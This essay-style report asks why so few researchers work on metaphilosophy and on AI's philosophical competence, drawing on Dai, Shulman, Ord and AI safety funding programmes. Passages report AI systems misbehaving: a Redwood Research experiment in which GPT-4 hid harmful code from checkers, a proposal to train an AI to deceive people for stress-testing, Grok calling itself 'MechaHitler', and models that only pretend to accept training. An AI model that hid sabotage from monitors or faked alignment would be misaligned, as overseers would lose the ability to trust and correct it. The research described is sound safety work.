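Counterexamples can do more, because they can show that a definition is wrong without an experiment. If you think being black is part of what it means to be a raven, you can test that by imagining a bird exactly like a raven but dark grey. You would still call it a raven, so your definition was wrong. This works well for ravens because nearly everyone has the same reaction. In his draft chapter *Heuristics* (2023), the Oxford philosopher Timothy Williamson grants that counterexamples keep theorists honest but warns that some are fool's gold. Philosophy has no equivalent of an assay office, where suspect gold can be tested.

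The standard counterexample to the total view, a vast population with lives barely worth living, might seem convincing without being evidence against the view. Nobody can picture a trillion people, and Bentham's Bulldog notes that humans often neglect the scale of a problem because they can't visualise it. If people's negative reaction to the example comes from this limit of imagination, it isn't evidence about population ethics. Most people who have the reaction can't tell whether this is the cause.

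Philosophers can also make their ideas precise enough to program or to prove things about. *Philosophy: A Diseased Discipline* says that work on AI keeps philosophers honest because nobody can write a confused concept in a programming language. Programming does expose vagueness, but it doesn't show whether a precise view is correct. A critical-level view takes only one line of code, and the program runs equally well with a threshold of 1 or 2. Proofs have the same limit, because they show that a conclusion follows from its premises but not whether the premises are true.

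Finally, someone with a theory of how to do philosophy could test it on questions that people have already settled, for example by asking whether it would have led a philosopher in 1600 to reject the divine right of kings. This is the closest thing to an experiment in metaphilosophy, but the test questions are not typical, because philosophers often settled them with the help of facts. Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies the consequences of advanced AI, points out that arguments against letting women into professions came with false claims about how society would suffer. Some of those arguments also defeated themselves, because if women really didn't want to enter a profession, nobody needed to ban them from it. A theory could do well on such cases and still fail on questions that stay open when all the facts are in. Its inventor also knows the answers in advance and may have built the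 theory to fit them.

### Shulman's proposal

Shulman described a more ambitious idea in a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation. It starts from the fact that developers can train an AI to follow rules written in ordinary language. These can include rules of reasoning, such as "state your hypothesis before you look at the data" or "ask whether you would say the same if the political sides were swapped".

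Researchers would give different sets of rules to different AIs and see which AIs do best on questions whose answers people can check by an accepted method. They would prefer short sets, because a long enough list of rules could contain the answers. Then they would train an AI to deceive people while obeying the rules, and tighten the rules until it failed. They would give the surviving rules to AIs that work on harder topics, including philosophy. As a further test, they could give an AI only the data available in 1900 and see whether it can predict quantum mechanics.

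There is some evidence that parts of this can work. Shulman estimates that about half of the studies in leading scientific journals replicate, meaning that other scientists get the same result when they repeat them. Some journals now accept studies based on their plans, before anyone knows the results, and he says these studies replicate about as often as they should. This rule change made a large, measurable difference. He also mentions an experiment in which researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety group, tested ways to get correct programs from GPT-4 without letting through any of the harmful code it tried to hide in them. They made some progress but didn't catch everything.

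Shulman himself notes that researchers can test an AI on millions of questions about separate people's lives, but history has only a few large surprises, and they are connected. For example, an AI that has learned the right answer about quantum mechanics has already learned something about whether nuclear weapons are possible. So there may be too few independent cases to show which rules work well on big, unusual questions. Philosophical questions are more like those than like questions about individual lives.

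The rules that work on verifiable questions may also be wrong for unverifiable ones. Suppose an AI follows rules that favor simple theories even when they clash with intuition, and it gets 94 out of 100 verifiable questions right. Another AI, whose rules give more weight to strong intuitions, gets 88 right. The researchers choose the first set of rules because of those six extra correct answers about physics and elections. The rules lead the AI to the total view, which just adds up wellbeing, and it builds the large world. But the first set may have scored higher because human intuitions about very small and very fast objects are poor, and that doesn't show that our intuitions about lives barely worth living are poor too.

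Readers of Forethought's newsletter discussed how to fix this. One suggested that researchers also test the AIs on philosophical cases whose answers the researchers are confident about. The reader who had raised the problem thought this was better but not enough, because somebody first has to decide which answers count as right, and by what method. He also wanted people to ask whether the rules seem plausible in themselves. He seems right to me as a matter of logic, and this means that people have to do some metaphilosophy before Shulman's proposal can replace the rest.

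Whether AI methods that work for science will also work for philosophy depends on how different the two are. Williamson thinks philosophy differs from the sciences no more than they differ from one another. Theoretical physics, for example, may be closer to philosophy than to experimental physics. If he is right, rules that work across the sciences should work in philosophy too. Dai finds it suspicious that the same AI methods would happen to work equally well for both, since people understand how science works much better than how philosophy works. *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* sets out Williamson's view but leans towards Dai's.

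Shulman's proposal is most convincing as a way to remove bad habits. Wishful thinking and political loyalty spoil reasoning about almost everything, so an AI that loses them on verifiable questions will probably do better philosophy. The proposal is much less convincing as a way to choose between starting points when the choice has no verifiable consequences.

### Mathematics and the turn to short loops

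In 2026, Jared Lichtman, Terence Tao and colleagues published a new method for bounding certain sums over primitive sets, which are sets of whole numbers in which no number divides another. Output from GPT-5.4 Pro suggested the method, which mathematicians seem to have overlooked since Paul Erdős wrote about these sets in 1935. Mathematicians did not have to trust the output, because they can check a proof line by line or write it out for a program such as Lean to check. If a model suggested a new argument in population ethics, readers would soon find any contradictions, but they would have no accepted way to find out whether the conclusion was true.

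Easy checks also help developers improve the AI itself. A model can try a thousand proofs and keep the one that passes, and its developers can train it on the successes. Dai has warned for several years that AI could fall behind in philosophy because training needs either huge amounts of data or fast, inexpensive feedback, and philosophy has neither. Bentham's Bulldog thinks current models are better at philosophy than most undergraduates but worse than doctoral students. This is one person's impression, but it fits Dai's warning, because that level is far below suggesting a method that experts had missed for about 90 years.

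Even mathematicians can't check everything by machine. A program can confirm that a theorem follows from its definitions, but a mathematician still has to judge whether the definitions capture the idea she cares about, and that judgement is the most philosophical part of mathematics.

Some AI safety researchers who can run experiments have moved towards questions they can answer sooner. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind described moving away from trying to reverse-engineer models completely, which had proved very difficult. They now prefer practical safety problems on which they can measure progress with test tasks.

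This is discouraging for metaphilosophy, since those researchers had experiments to correct them and still found the ambitious version of their project too hard. But it also shows that people choose problems partly because they can get feedback quickly. If some dangers can't be found through quick feedback, a field that chooses problems this way will tend to miss them.

A more awkward challenge for Dai came from a commenter on Nanda's essay who disliked the turn to short feedback loops. He thought open-ended curiosity drives important science, but still found metaphilosophy hard to trust. He asked Dai for a detailed account of what has gone best in the world and how philosophical competence contributed to it.

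Dai admitted that it was hard to think of really good examples, because humans are very bad at philosophy. He offered the game theory behind nuclear deterrence, the influence of economics on government policy, and the fact that some philosophers and effective altruists recognised moral uncertainty and the importance of AI safety. The reader found economics the most solid. He wasn't sure that game theory had made nuclear war less likely, and noted that John von Neumann, one of its founders, was very aggressive. He thought the clearest successes of analytic philosophy were cases where it turned into science or mathematics, as with probability. He added that if people are so bad at philosophy, they should look for strategies that don't require much of it.

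Dai's list is also about philosophical competence rather than metaphilosophy. None of the examples is a clear case of somebody working out how to do philosophy and then doing it better, so a funder looking for a precedent won't find one here. The lack of a precedent doesn't prove that it can't happen, since hardly anyone has tried with AI in mind.

### What missing feedback costs

Even if people were rewarded according to the good they could expect to do, the lack of feedback would still keep them away to some extent, and rightly, because fair pay doesn't make anyone better at noticing mistakes. This explanation is therefore evidence about the work itself.

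The size of the loss depends mostly on how long the arguments are. Suppose an empirical researcher's experiments catch 80 percent of mistakes and a metaphilosopher has no check. With 20-step arguments, the empirical researcher gets everything right a little over twice as often as the metaphilosopher. Metaphilosophy's advantage from having so few people was a factor of about 40 on the more cautious formula, which is much larger than this loss. With 100-step arguments, the empirical researcher gets everything right about 60 times as often, which more than cancels the advantage.

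But metaphilosophers can catch some mistakes without experiments. If they catch half of them by checking for consistency, looking for counterexamples and consulting critical colleagues, the factor of 60 falls to about 5. These numbers are invented and leave out any difference in how much a correct result is worth. Still, the example suggests that metaphilosophers should keep arguments short and show them to critics early, and that the case against the whole subject depends heavily on how many mistakes philosophers catch.

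Researchers could partly measure how well philosophers and AI models catch philosophical mistakes by planting errors in arguments and counting how many each group finds. This would be metaphilosophy with a short feedback loop. It would work for invalid steps and shifts in a word's meaning, but not for false premises about what matters, because the experimenters would first have to know which premises were false.

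## Why is progress so hard to show to others?

A philosopher can make progress without knowing it, and she can know she has made progress without being able to show it to anyone else. Suppose she works out the correct threshold for a critical-level view of population ethics. She has made progress even if she later loses confidence in the answer and drops it. If she has good reasons to trust the answer, she also knows that she has made progress. But a funder who reads her paper may find it no more convincing than ten others that defend different thresholds. The funder could have this difficulty even if her paper contained no mistakes, so it is separate from the lack of experiments to correct her.

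In October 2025 a philosopher who had moved to AI safety full time gave Dai a real example. Derek Parfit, one of the best-known moral philosophers of his time, spent decades on *On What Matters*, a book that tries to settle the basic questions of ethics. He worked hard to convince other philosophers, but very few agreed. Some of them didn't share the intuitions he started from, and he had no argument that would change their minds, so even if he was right, he couldn't show it.

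### How Ord divides his time

Toby Ord, who estimated for Dai how many philosophers engage with AI safety, described the same difficulty in his own work. He was splitting his research time about evenly between a series of essays on AI scaling (how models improve as developers use more computing power) and philosophical work on the long-run future, existential risk and how to govern the world after human-level AI. He found it much easier to demonstrate progress on scaling, and more people wanted to read about it. He was less sure he was on the right path with the philosophy, but he suspected that it was generally more important and that demand doesn't track importance very well.

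Readers can't check an argument about how much future people matter against published data, as they can with some results about AI. For example, in the interview *Toby Ord on graphs AI companies would prefer you didn't (fully) understand*, Ord points out that halving a model's remaining error takes about a million times as much computing power, so ten times the computing power removes only about 11 percent of the error. Anyone who doubts this can fit the curve to the data, whatever they think about ethics.

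Ord said that each of his essays on scaling gets some pushback, which leads him to the next one. So progress on scaling is easier to make as well as easier to show, because critics who understand a result can find the mistakes in it.

Dai questioned whether the scaling essays were the best use of Ord's training, since they looked like empirical work that many people could do, and very few professional philosophers worry about AI risk. Dai wasn't sure that Ord had been wrong to write them, but thought that if he had, it was because someone without his training would soon have done the same work. Another commenter doubted that anyone would have, because he saw nobody else in effective altruism doing similar analysis. Ord was also puzzled that nobody outside the AI companies had done it before him. Apparently a topic can be popular and easy to judge and still have too few people working on it,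 which makes it harder to infer that Ord's time would do more good elsewhere. Ord himself suspects that the philosophy matters more. That is only an impression, but he had no obvious motive to play down the work that was winning him readers.

### Dai's argument about legible problems

Partly in response to this conversation, Dai wrote *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025). It calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers find it obvious or can understand it. The argument runs roughly as follows:

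1. Leaders are unlikely to deploy an AI, or to let others deploy one, while a legible safety problem looks unsolved.
2. Other problems are illegible, because they are obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot. Leaders may well deploy an AI while these remain unsolved.
3. Solving a legible problem therefore brings deployment forward and leaves less time for the illegible ones.
4. Solving an illegible problem directly doesn't bring deployment forward, but developers are unlikely to use a solution to a problem they don't see.
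5. So for reducing existential risk, work on highly legible problems has low or even negative expected value. The most valuable work is to make illegible problems legible, which is almost as good as solving them.

Dai adds that researchers and funders tend to miss the same problems as leaders do, so these problems also end up neglected.

Dai thought of the argument when he woke up one morning. He had long asked for more philosophers in AI safety, but he had felt bad when he heard that Carlsmith was joining Anthropic, and he didn't know why. He decided that he had really wanted philosophers to work on problems that other people couldn't see yet.

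An earlier form of the argument appears in the 2023 discussion of *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy*. Connor Leahy wanted to gain time through regulation, and Dai asked what would happen if people secured a pause by warning about deceptive AI and somebody then solved deception. The pause would end, leaving less time for everything else. Leahy agreed that regulation wasn't a full solution but thought the extra time was still well worth having. Dai also said that since 2012 he had considered metaphilosophy the AI-related topic on which he was least likely to do harm.

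Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is one visible problem and one hidden problem, and the chance that somebody has solved the hidden one rises by 4 percentage points a year. If companies wait for a solution to the visible problem, they deploy in year 10, with a 40 percent chance that the hidden one is solved too. If extra researchers on the visible problem bring deployment forward to year 8, that chance falls to 32 percent.

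Now suppose companies deploy in year 8 whatever happens. The extra researchers raise the chance of solving the visible problem by then from 50 to 70 percent. Other people might instead spend their time explaining the hidden problem, and attract enough researchers to raise the chance of solving it by year 8 from 32 to 42 percent. The table shows the chance that both problems are solved by deployment.

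| | Companies wait for visible problems | Companies deploy in year 8 regardless |
|---|---|---|
| No extra work | 40% | 16% |
| Extra work on the visible problem | 32% | 22% |
| Extra work explaining the hidden problem | close to 100% | 21% |

The "close to 100%" figure assumes that the hidden problem can be solved and that companies wait until somebody solves it. With these numbers, extra work on the visible problem does harm on average if there is more than about a 44 percent chance that companies wait. Explaining the hidden problem helps in both columns.

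### Would leaders wait?

Several readers disputed the first premise. One called it "the halt assumption" and pointed out that AI companies had plenty of unsolved safety problems and weren't stopping. About a week after xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with the company. The contract is weak evidence about what leaders would do if they saw a much greater danger, but another reader expected competitive pressure to keep them from stopping even if somebody clearly showed them a 20 percent chance of catastrophe.

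Dai replied that one can replace "legible" with "actually likely to hold up deployment", and the conclusion follows for those problems. His examples included chatbots that openly wish for human extinction or help terrorists build bioweapons. The substitution makes the argument valid but much narrower, since leaders can understand a problem without delaying deployment because of it.

Carlsmith's job may be an example of this. One commenter thought it extremely unlikely that a poor document describing Claude's behaviour would make Anthropic slow down. In their view, without Carlsmith, dangerous AI would arrive just as soon and the document would be worse. If that is right, his work doesn't shorten the time available, and Dai's worry doesn't apply to it. Someone else suggested that a philosopher could make neglected problems legible to Anthropic's staff. Dai called this a good point and hoped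 Carlsmith would do more of it.

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training models on human ratings, had raised another objection some years earlier. As Dai restates it, researchers sometimes have to solve a legible problem, such as making current models behave, before they can learn how to solve a less legible one, such as controlling much more capable models. Dai questioned how strong this dependence was and wondered whether even less legible problems would be a safer choice. Neither of them quantified how much researchers learn from the early work, and the amount probably varies by problem.

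### Does importance track legibility?

The commenter who named the halt assumption also worried that people might already see the important problems fairly well, and that *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* would draw scarce researchers away from urgent work into "fruitless navel-gazing". He wanted a list of neglected problems but suspected that many had been neglected for good reason. Dai pointed him to his own 2019 list and to the philosopher who had said that the problems on it were important but that AI researchers had little interest in them. The philosopher's informed opinion supports Dai, but one opinion can't show how often neglected problems turn out to matter.

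Another reader argued that problems become easier to solve as they become legible. Just before AI becomes dangerous, researchers will be able to produce the dangerous behaviour in a small model and test remedies on it. Dai had compared equally tractable problems, but in practice legible problems tend to be more tractable.

This seems right about an AI that deceives its overseers, but much less right about the AI that has to choose between two populations, because more capable models won't make a wrong choice there any easier to see. So more important problems probably do tend to be more legible to some extent across AI safety as a whole, but less so among the problems a metaphilosopher would work on.

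A different commenter thought the disagreement was about which problems leaders can already see. Many empirical researchers believe that company executives don't understand the problems they study, and that these problems will become obvious in time for the research to be useful. On this view, they already follow something like Dai's advice. Unlike Dai, they think deception or sabotage by AI is still illegible to the people who matter, and they don't share his doubt that leaders will ever notice the philosophical problems without help.

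### A suspicious kind of argument

One commenter agreed with much of what Dai wrote but distrusted the form of the argument, which is that people should avoid doing something plainly good because others will respond by doing something bad. The usual answer to such arguments is that "good things are good" and that people should deal with the bad response directly.

Dai asked the commenter whether he was equally suspicious of the argument against making AI more capable. The commenter said that capabilities research builds a dangerous thing directly and depends less on other people's bad decisions. Dai answered that a purely theoretical advance doesn't build anything, and that even a very capable AI does harm only if somebody deploys it too early or fails to secure it. Capabilities researchers could also say that good things are good, since everyone eventually wants AI that is both safe and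 capable.

Dai's comparison shows that people in AI safety can't reject every argument of this form, because most of them accept one, but not that legible work does much harm. Arguments that depend on how others will react are suspect because those reactions are hard to predict, and here legible work could help or harm, depending on whether companies wait.

The case for explaining neglected problems is safer because it holds under either prediction. In the *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader called such work "robustly high value". In reply, Dai asked the reader to tell other philosophers this. Dai no longer thought attacking the problems directly was the best use of philosophers' time, and wanted them to start by making the problems legible to AI researchers, decision-makers and the public.

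### Which problems have become easier to see?

Many readers asked for examples, so a few days later Dai published *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* (2025), a list of about 25 problems he had spent years trying to explain. They include decision theory, metaphilosophy, the concentration of power after human-level AI, and the manipulation of humans by AI. He thought some had become more legible over time, perhaps partly because of his efforts, but didn't say which.

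Concentration of power and AI persuasion seem to be problems people already know about, since Dai discusses a movement to work on them and on AI welfare in a separate note. But Dai worries that the movement won't mention either how long solutions might take or that defending people against persuasive AI may require solving metaphilosophy, so the philosophical part of a well-known problem could still go unnoticed.

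Dai considers the philosophical competence of AI still largely illegible. A reader of his first essay suggested four reasons why a problem might be illegible: it may affect only future systems, take a long chain of explanation to understand, conflict with a mistaken assumption about present systems, or be emotionally or politically inconvenient. At least the first two apply to metaphilosophy. Better writing can shorten an explanation, but it does little about inconvenience. For example, Dai thinks that people often adopt moral views to gain status, and that they ignore this because talking about status lowers their own.

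Dai felt somewhat hopeless when he saw the whole list in one place. One hope was that future AI advisors would understand the problems even if today's leaders don't, but those advisors would have to be good at philosophy, and making AI good at philosophy is the problem he started with. In the LessWrong discussion of *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, a reader wondered whether developers could make AI better at philosophy relative to its other abilities. He wasn't sure, because the skills philosophers rely on, such as precise reasoning and noticing their own confusion, would make an AI more capable at almost everything.

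Dai's other suggestion was to convince leaders that important problems they can't see probably exist, so they shouldn't base deployment decisions only on the problems they can see. This takes much less explaining than 25 separate problems. However, it gives leaders no way to tell when deployment is safe, since there could always be another problem nobody has noticed.

### What Dai could have done differently

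Some readers partly blame Dai. One argued in the discussion of *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* that anyone who wants to start a field has to build it, above all by showing that its problems are tractable. Eliezer Yudkowsky drew a large community to the study of rationality with long series of essays and even fan fiction. MIRI published slow but visible progress on theoretical alignment, mostly outside peer-reviewed journals, and other researchers followed up on it. The reader thought Dai would have gained at least a small following if he had published steady progress reports on metaphilosophy between the ages of 35 and 45.

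This is probably true, but the word "small" matters. By McAleese's count, agent foundations, the field closest to MIRI's theoretical work, had about 8 full-time researchers in 2025. Dai also said that he had made little progress, so he had few results to publish, though he could have written up failed attempts and well-defined smaller problems for others to try. Another reader looked at a few of his posts on related subjects, found them short and not very concrete, and would have preferred a long series or a paper.

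Dai considered recruiting people by using his fame from cryptocurrency, or by funding a prize or grants himself. He held back partly from inertia and uncertainty about the return, but also because he feared attracting people who don't think carefully enough. He also worried that paying people to take an interest would suggest that the ideas couldn't attract them on their merits. One commenter recommended hiring an organiser and running regular retreats, which had worked well for him in finding collaborators.

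More academic papers wouldn't necessarily have made real progress easier to recognise. A former philosophy graduate student in the same discussion recalled a professor's cynical theory that reviewers are keener to accept a paper that doesn't mention an interesting flaw in its own argument, because they spot the flaw and see an easy chance to publish a reply. To the extent that philosophers act on this, publications and citations are a poor guide to who is getting closer to the truth.

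### A word that puts people off

The reader who asked in 2026 whether even one full-time metaphilosopher was too many also disliked the word "metaphilosophy". He said people bring clumsy intuitions about philosophy to it, and that the word doesn't distinguish Dai's project from what Plato or Kant did, although the project is supposed to be different. He also said that arguments about which level a claim belongs to soon become confusing, and that many people picture "guy who uses the word metaphilosophy" as somebody to avoid.

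He admitted he had no clearly better name. His suggestions included "rigorous epistemology", which seems to leave out ethics, and "agent foundations", which other researchers already use for something else. A commenter in 2023 had suggested that people in AI safety who look down on academic philosophy might prefer to talk about metacognition or how minds form theories.

Leahy thought the subject itself was off-putting. In the 2023 discussion of *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy*, he said that raising it uses up "weirdness points", or credibility that an advocate could use for more practical proposals. Dai asked whether he had ever seen this happen. Leahy said "absolutely", but then gave hypothetical examples of how a politician worried about jobs or a housewife worried about her pension would react to talk of immortal superintelligences and simulated souls. He said he was exaggerating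 for comic effect.

The name "metaphilosophy" is probably a minor cause. Carlsmith writes about "human-like philosophy" and Forethought about whether AI could help solve philosophy. Both titles are easy to understand, but few people have taken up the work under those names either.

### If funders could recognise good work

If every funder could see the expected value of each project and paid for it in advance, Ord's philosophical work would receive as much funding as its importance deserved, however few people asked for it. Researchers put off by the word "metaphilosophy" would have a good reason to overcome their reluctance. By this test, the difficulty of showing progress is mostly a sign that funders misprice the work, rather than that the work has little value.

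Funders may still be acting sensibly. Suppose a funder receives 20 proposals on metaphilosophy, of which one is worth ten times as much as a typical empirical project and the other 19 are worth nothing. If she can't tell them apart, each is worth half an empirical project on average, and she is right to reject them all. A commenter on *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* who had given up a lot of income to work on such problems asked how anyone could tell people like him, who were making something worthwhile understandable, from people who were wasting their time. Even a crude way to judge proposals would help. If the funder could reliably throw out 10 of the worthless ones, the remaining 10 would be worth as much on average as typical empirical projects.

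Fair rewards wouldn't fix everything, because a correct answer does good only if somebody uses it. Ord doubted that AI developers much wanted philosophical work or would let it influence what they deploy, unless the philosopher also put a lot of effort into meeting and persuading the right people. Suppose a project has a 2 percent chance of producing a useful result, and developers who can't judge the result have a 10 percent chance of adopting it. The project then has a 0.2 percent chance of helping. If developers could judge the result, and the chance of adoption rose to 50 percent, the project would have a 1 percent chance of helping. Until then, the work is worth a fifth as much, and a fair reward would be smaller in proportion.

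In 2023, Dai wrote in the discussion of *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* that even solving metaphilosophy might not help enough if many people couldn't recognise the solution as correct. He thought there was at least a chance that a correct solution would look obviously right, especially if no wrong solutions were already competing with it.

Making results easier to judge raises the value of every later result, but it doesn't help if there are none. Explaining the *problem* could do good before anyone has solved it, because leaders who understand it might delay deployment. The philosopher who told Dai about Parfit thought companies might well press ahead anyway. He still agreed that explaining the problems was valuable, because people who understood them would be more likely to set future AIs to work on them.

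## Do money and careers pull people elsewhere?

Suppose two people have read Dai and think he is probably right, but they also need to earn a living. One has just finished a master's degree in machine learning, and the other has a new doctorate in philosophy. The programmes, grants and jobs described here were on offer in 2025 and 2026.

### The machine learning graduate

She would probably look first at MATS, a fellowship that trains AI safety researchers in Berkeley and London. Its 12-week programme starting in January 2027 offers a stipend of $6,400 a month plus housing, meals and travel (MATS, 2026). Fellows also get up to $16,000 a month for computing power on technical tracks and up to $8,000 on other tracks. The stipend is the same on every track, so MATS wouldn't pay her more to run experiments than to think about foundations, but her career prospects afterwards would depend on which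 she chose.

The summer 2026 programme had places for 120 fellows and 100 mentors, more than ever before. One large group of mentors runs a shared empirical stream. At the start, dozens of researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI, Redwood Research and other groups pitch projects to the fellows, who have about a week to try some out before stating their preferences. According to MATS, fellows in this stream often get funding to finish their projects afterwards, which usually leads to a paper with the fellow as first or joint first author. Many go on to work at the organisations that pitched the projects.

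She could also stay longer. In recent cohorts, MATS accepted about 80 percent of the fellows who applied for a 6- to 12-month extension. For the autumn 2026 cohort, MATS (2026) advertised $7,680 a month during the extension, or about $92,000 for a full year, on top of the $19,200 for the main programme.

MATS also reports that 75 percent of its alumni from before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency and security. Some of them would have found such jobs anyway, because MATS picks people who are already able and keen. But even without knowing how much the fellowship itself helped, the graduate can see that most people who take this route end up working in the field.

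Later she could apply for a grant of her own. In *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025), Open Philanthropy, the largest funder in the field, expected to spend about $40 million in five months, in grants of $50,000 to $5 million. Applicants began with a 300-word summary, and the funder encouraged people who had barely thought about the topics to apply. It listed 21 research areas and marked eight as favourites, all of which involve working directly on language models, for example by looking for inputs that make a model misbehave or by testing whether it only pretends to accept its training. The philanthropic funder Schmidt Sciences also offered grants for technical research in its *Request for Proposal, Science of Trustworthy AI (2026)*, with up to $1 million in one tier and up to $5 million or more in another.

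If she chose metaphilosophy instead, she would have to design the project herself and find someone able to judge it. A year later, she might have to explain to an employer why she hadn't published anything. These drawbacks could outweigh the stipend.

Suppose a year of empirical work gives her a 75 percent chance of a safety job that pays $200,000 a year, and a year of metaphilosophy gives her a 25 percent chance. If she doesn't get that job, she takes one that pays $100,000. Her expected salary is then $175,000 after the empirical year and $125,000 after the metaphilosophy year. If the gap lasts three years, metaphilosophy costs her $150,000 in expected salary, more than the fellowship and a full year's extension would pay her together. The salaries and the 25 percent are invented, but the example shows why equal stipends don't make the choice neutral. To make it neutral, a funder would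 have to pay her the difference or offer her a lasting job.

### The philosopher

The obvious path for a philosopher is an academic job. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster and former philosophy graduate student, described that path in the discussion of *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy*. He guessed that a few hundred people a year do roughly what Dai did, asking what each subject rests on until they reach philosophy, and then become graduate students. In his account, they eventually decide they will never answer all their questions but might at least publish in good journals and add something to a subfield. He estimated that about ten thousand people start graduate work in philosophy each year, and he thought most of them were less ambitious about finding answers than this group.

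Many people get quite close to metaphilosophy and then specialise in something else. If the estimate of a few hundred is even roughly right, the shortage of metaphilosophers isn't caused by a lack of people who care about such questions.

Dai asked whether philosophers get too attached to their own ideas. He had read some of the academic work on decision theory and on puzzles about an observer's position, and most authors didn't seem to try very hard to find flaws in their own proposals. Kokotajlo thought this was probably part of the explanation. He had noticed that candidates on the academic job market had an incentive to double down on their views, because doing so made them seem impressive. He also passed on the professor's theory that authors do better to leave an interesting flaw out of a paper.

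The evidence for this is one person's memory and one professor's cynical guess. If it is even partly true, it matters more for metaphilosophy than for most subjects, because little can correct a dogmatic metaphilosopher except her own willingness to look for mistakes. A dogmatic chemist at least runs experiments that sometimes prove her wrong. A job market that rewards people for hiding their doubts would remove some of the people best suited to metaphilosophy before they reached a permanent post. Those who get tenure are much freer to choose their topics, though some people without these pressures have also chosen other work.

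Philosophers have more options in AI safety than they had a few years ago. MATS has a theory track and lists formal philosophy among the backgrounds of its strong candidates, but it also wants "serious mathematical maturity". In the track's agent foundations stream, a fellow's suitability is roughly proportional to philosophical skill multiplied by mathematical skill. On a scale of 1 to 10, someone with 9 for philosophy and 2 for mathematics would score 18, while someone with 6 for each would score 36. An ethicist who last did mathematics at school would score poorly.

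Two other streams would suit such a person better. One studies AI welfare, including what it takes for a being to matter morally. The other tries to make models better at tasks that are hard to verify and have no clear right answer, but on which people still seem able to make progress by argument. Its mentors expect AI to advise people on important questions soon, and they worry that ordinary commercial training won't improve this kind of reasoning and may make it worse, for instance by teaching models to flatter. This is work on philosophical competence, though the stream doesn't call it that. It isn't quite metaphilosophy, but it is one of the most relevant places to start for a fellow who wants a theory of what makes an argument good.

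In 2023, Connor Leahy gave the lack of good institutions, norms, groups and funding as one reason for not working on metaphilosophy. Dai answered that this was also an opportunity. Leahy agreed, and said that in Dai's position he would start by building a company or institution, because it would test his ideas against reality and grow stronger over time. Leahy's complaint is less true now. The Cosmos Institute, which funds projects on AI and human autonomy, picked some of its latest grantees from a seminar on philosophy and AI at Oxford, according to its *Announcing 80 New Cosmos Grantees*. There are also prizes and fellowships for automating philosophy.

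But these are mostly short commitments, and funders can change their minds quickly. Coefficient Giving, the funder behind the $40 million call, was named Open Philanthropy until late 2025. Its *Request for Proposals* on AI for forecasting and sound reasoning sought AI that helps people reason in a structured and quantified way, which overlaps with philosophical competence. Applications closed on 7 February 2026. By 25 February, Coefficient Giving was winding down the fund behind this request and expected to support fewer projects than it had announced, which would have taught philosophers who had spent months on a proposal to be careful about relying on such funding.

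Jobs at AI labs last longer. Arb Research lists a Character team at Anthropic, led by the philosopher Amanda Askell, and a separate team on model welfare. A philosopher could do useful work on either, but the employer has already chosen the topic. Someone with a new philosophy PhD might get a secure job for their philosophical skill and still have only their evenings to study what makes someone good at philosophy.

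### Why philosophers don't come forward

When Dai asked why so few philosophers work with alignment researchers, Toby Ord first gave a simpler reason than incentives, which was that almost no academic philosophers have heard of these questions. He said that persuading people to change their life's work usually takes hours of conversation to have any chance of success, and is especially hard for someone outside their field.

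Recruitment may take less effort than this suggests. Suppose it takes ten hours of conversation with each philosopher, and one in 20 then changes fields. Each recruit would take 200 hours, or five weeks of one person's time, which would be well worth it for a field with perhaps five full-time equivalents. But somebody has to do the recruiting, and Dai said that as an outsider to academic philosophy he found it hard even to see what the obstacles were.

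Ord gave a different explanation for the 50 or so philosophers who already engage with AI safety or effective altruism. Ord said that some haven't seen Dai's list of questions, and others aren't convinced that these are the best questions for them to work on. The list, *Problems in AI Alignment that philosophers could potentially contribute to* (2019), covers decision theory, ethics in an infinite universe and how to distribute the benefits of advanced AI fairly, and has a separate heading for metaphilosophy. Six years later, a few philosophers had told Dai that the list was helpful or that they would think about working on some of the problems, but he knew of no concrete results.

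Ord also mentioned incentives, but he thought part of the problem was a lack of credible signals. Philosophers have little reason to believe that the work is important, that people in AI safety badly want it, or that developers would use the answers when deciding what to deploy. Anyone can tell a philosopher that their work matters, so a credible signal has to be one that would be expensive to send without meaning it, such as offering a permanent job or promising not to release a model until somebody has answered a particular question.

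The companies' recent hires are signals of this kind, and they may have changed the situation since Ord wrote in October 2025. But a philosopher who looks at these hires will conclude that companies want help with the character and behaviour of their models, and will have much less reason to think they want a theory of philosophical reasoning.

Dai found the situation alarming and compared alignment teams without professional philosophers to a group trying to build a particle collider with engineers but no physicists. He wondered whether companies avoid philosophers because professional oversight has gone badly elsewhere, as when bioethicists hindered trials that would have deliberately infected volunteers with COVID. Dai also acknowledged a weakness in his comparison: physicists would bring settled knowledge to a collider project, but philosophers have no settled theory of ethics or of their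 own methods for engineers to apply. So a company that hires no metaphilosophers may be overlooking a problem that has no available answer.

The philosopher who told Dai about Parfit faced this choice when he decided to work on AI. He seriously considered questions like those on Dai's list, but he estimated that each would require reading and thinking hard about at least ten papers, and probably writing something as long as a book, which few people would read. AI researchers didn't seem to want such work either, so he chose other safety research. Better pay would make up for having few readers, but it wouldn't make the questions easier.

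### Long grants and slow recognition

Economists have studied whether the way funders pay scientists affects how adventurous their research is. In *Incentives and Creativity* (2011), Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso compared two groups of leading life scientists in the United States. The first was 73 people the Howard Hughes Medical Institute appointed as investigators in the mid-1990s. The institute funded people rather than projects, for five years at a time, and usually renewed their appointments at least once. Investigators could change direction, and those who lost their support had about two years to wind down. The second group was 393 winners of prestigious early-career prizes who relied on standard government grants. Those grants typically lasted three to five years, paid for a specified project, and were hard to renew after a failure.

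The researchers weighted the second group so that its members' earlier careers resembled those of the first. They estimated that a Howard Hughes appointment raised a scientist's output of papers by 39 percent, and output of papers in the top 1 percent by citations by 96 percent. Howard Hughes investigators also failed more often, publishing 35 percent more papers that were cited less than any they had written before their appointment. This is what you would expect if secure scientists take more risks.

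The institute chose whom to appoint, so this wasn't an experiment. Its selectors may have noticed promise that didn't show up in publication records, and it also funded people generously. Patience therefore probably doesn't account for all of the 96 percent, though the rise in failures is hard to explain by better selection alone.

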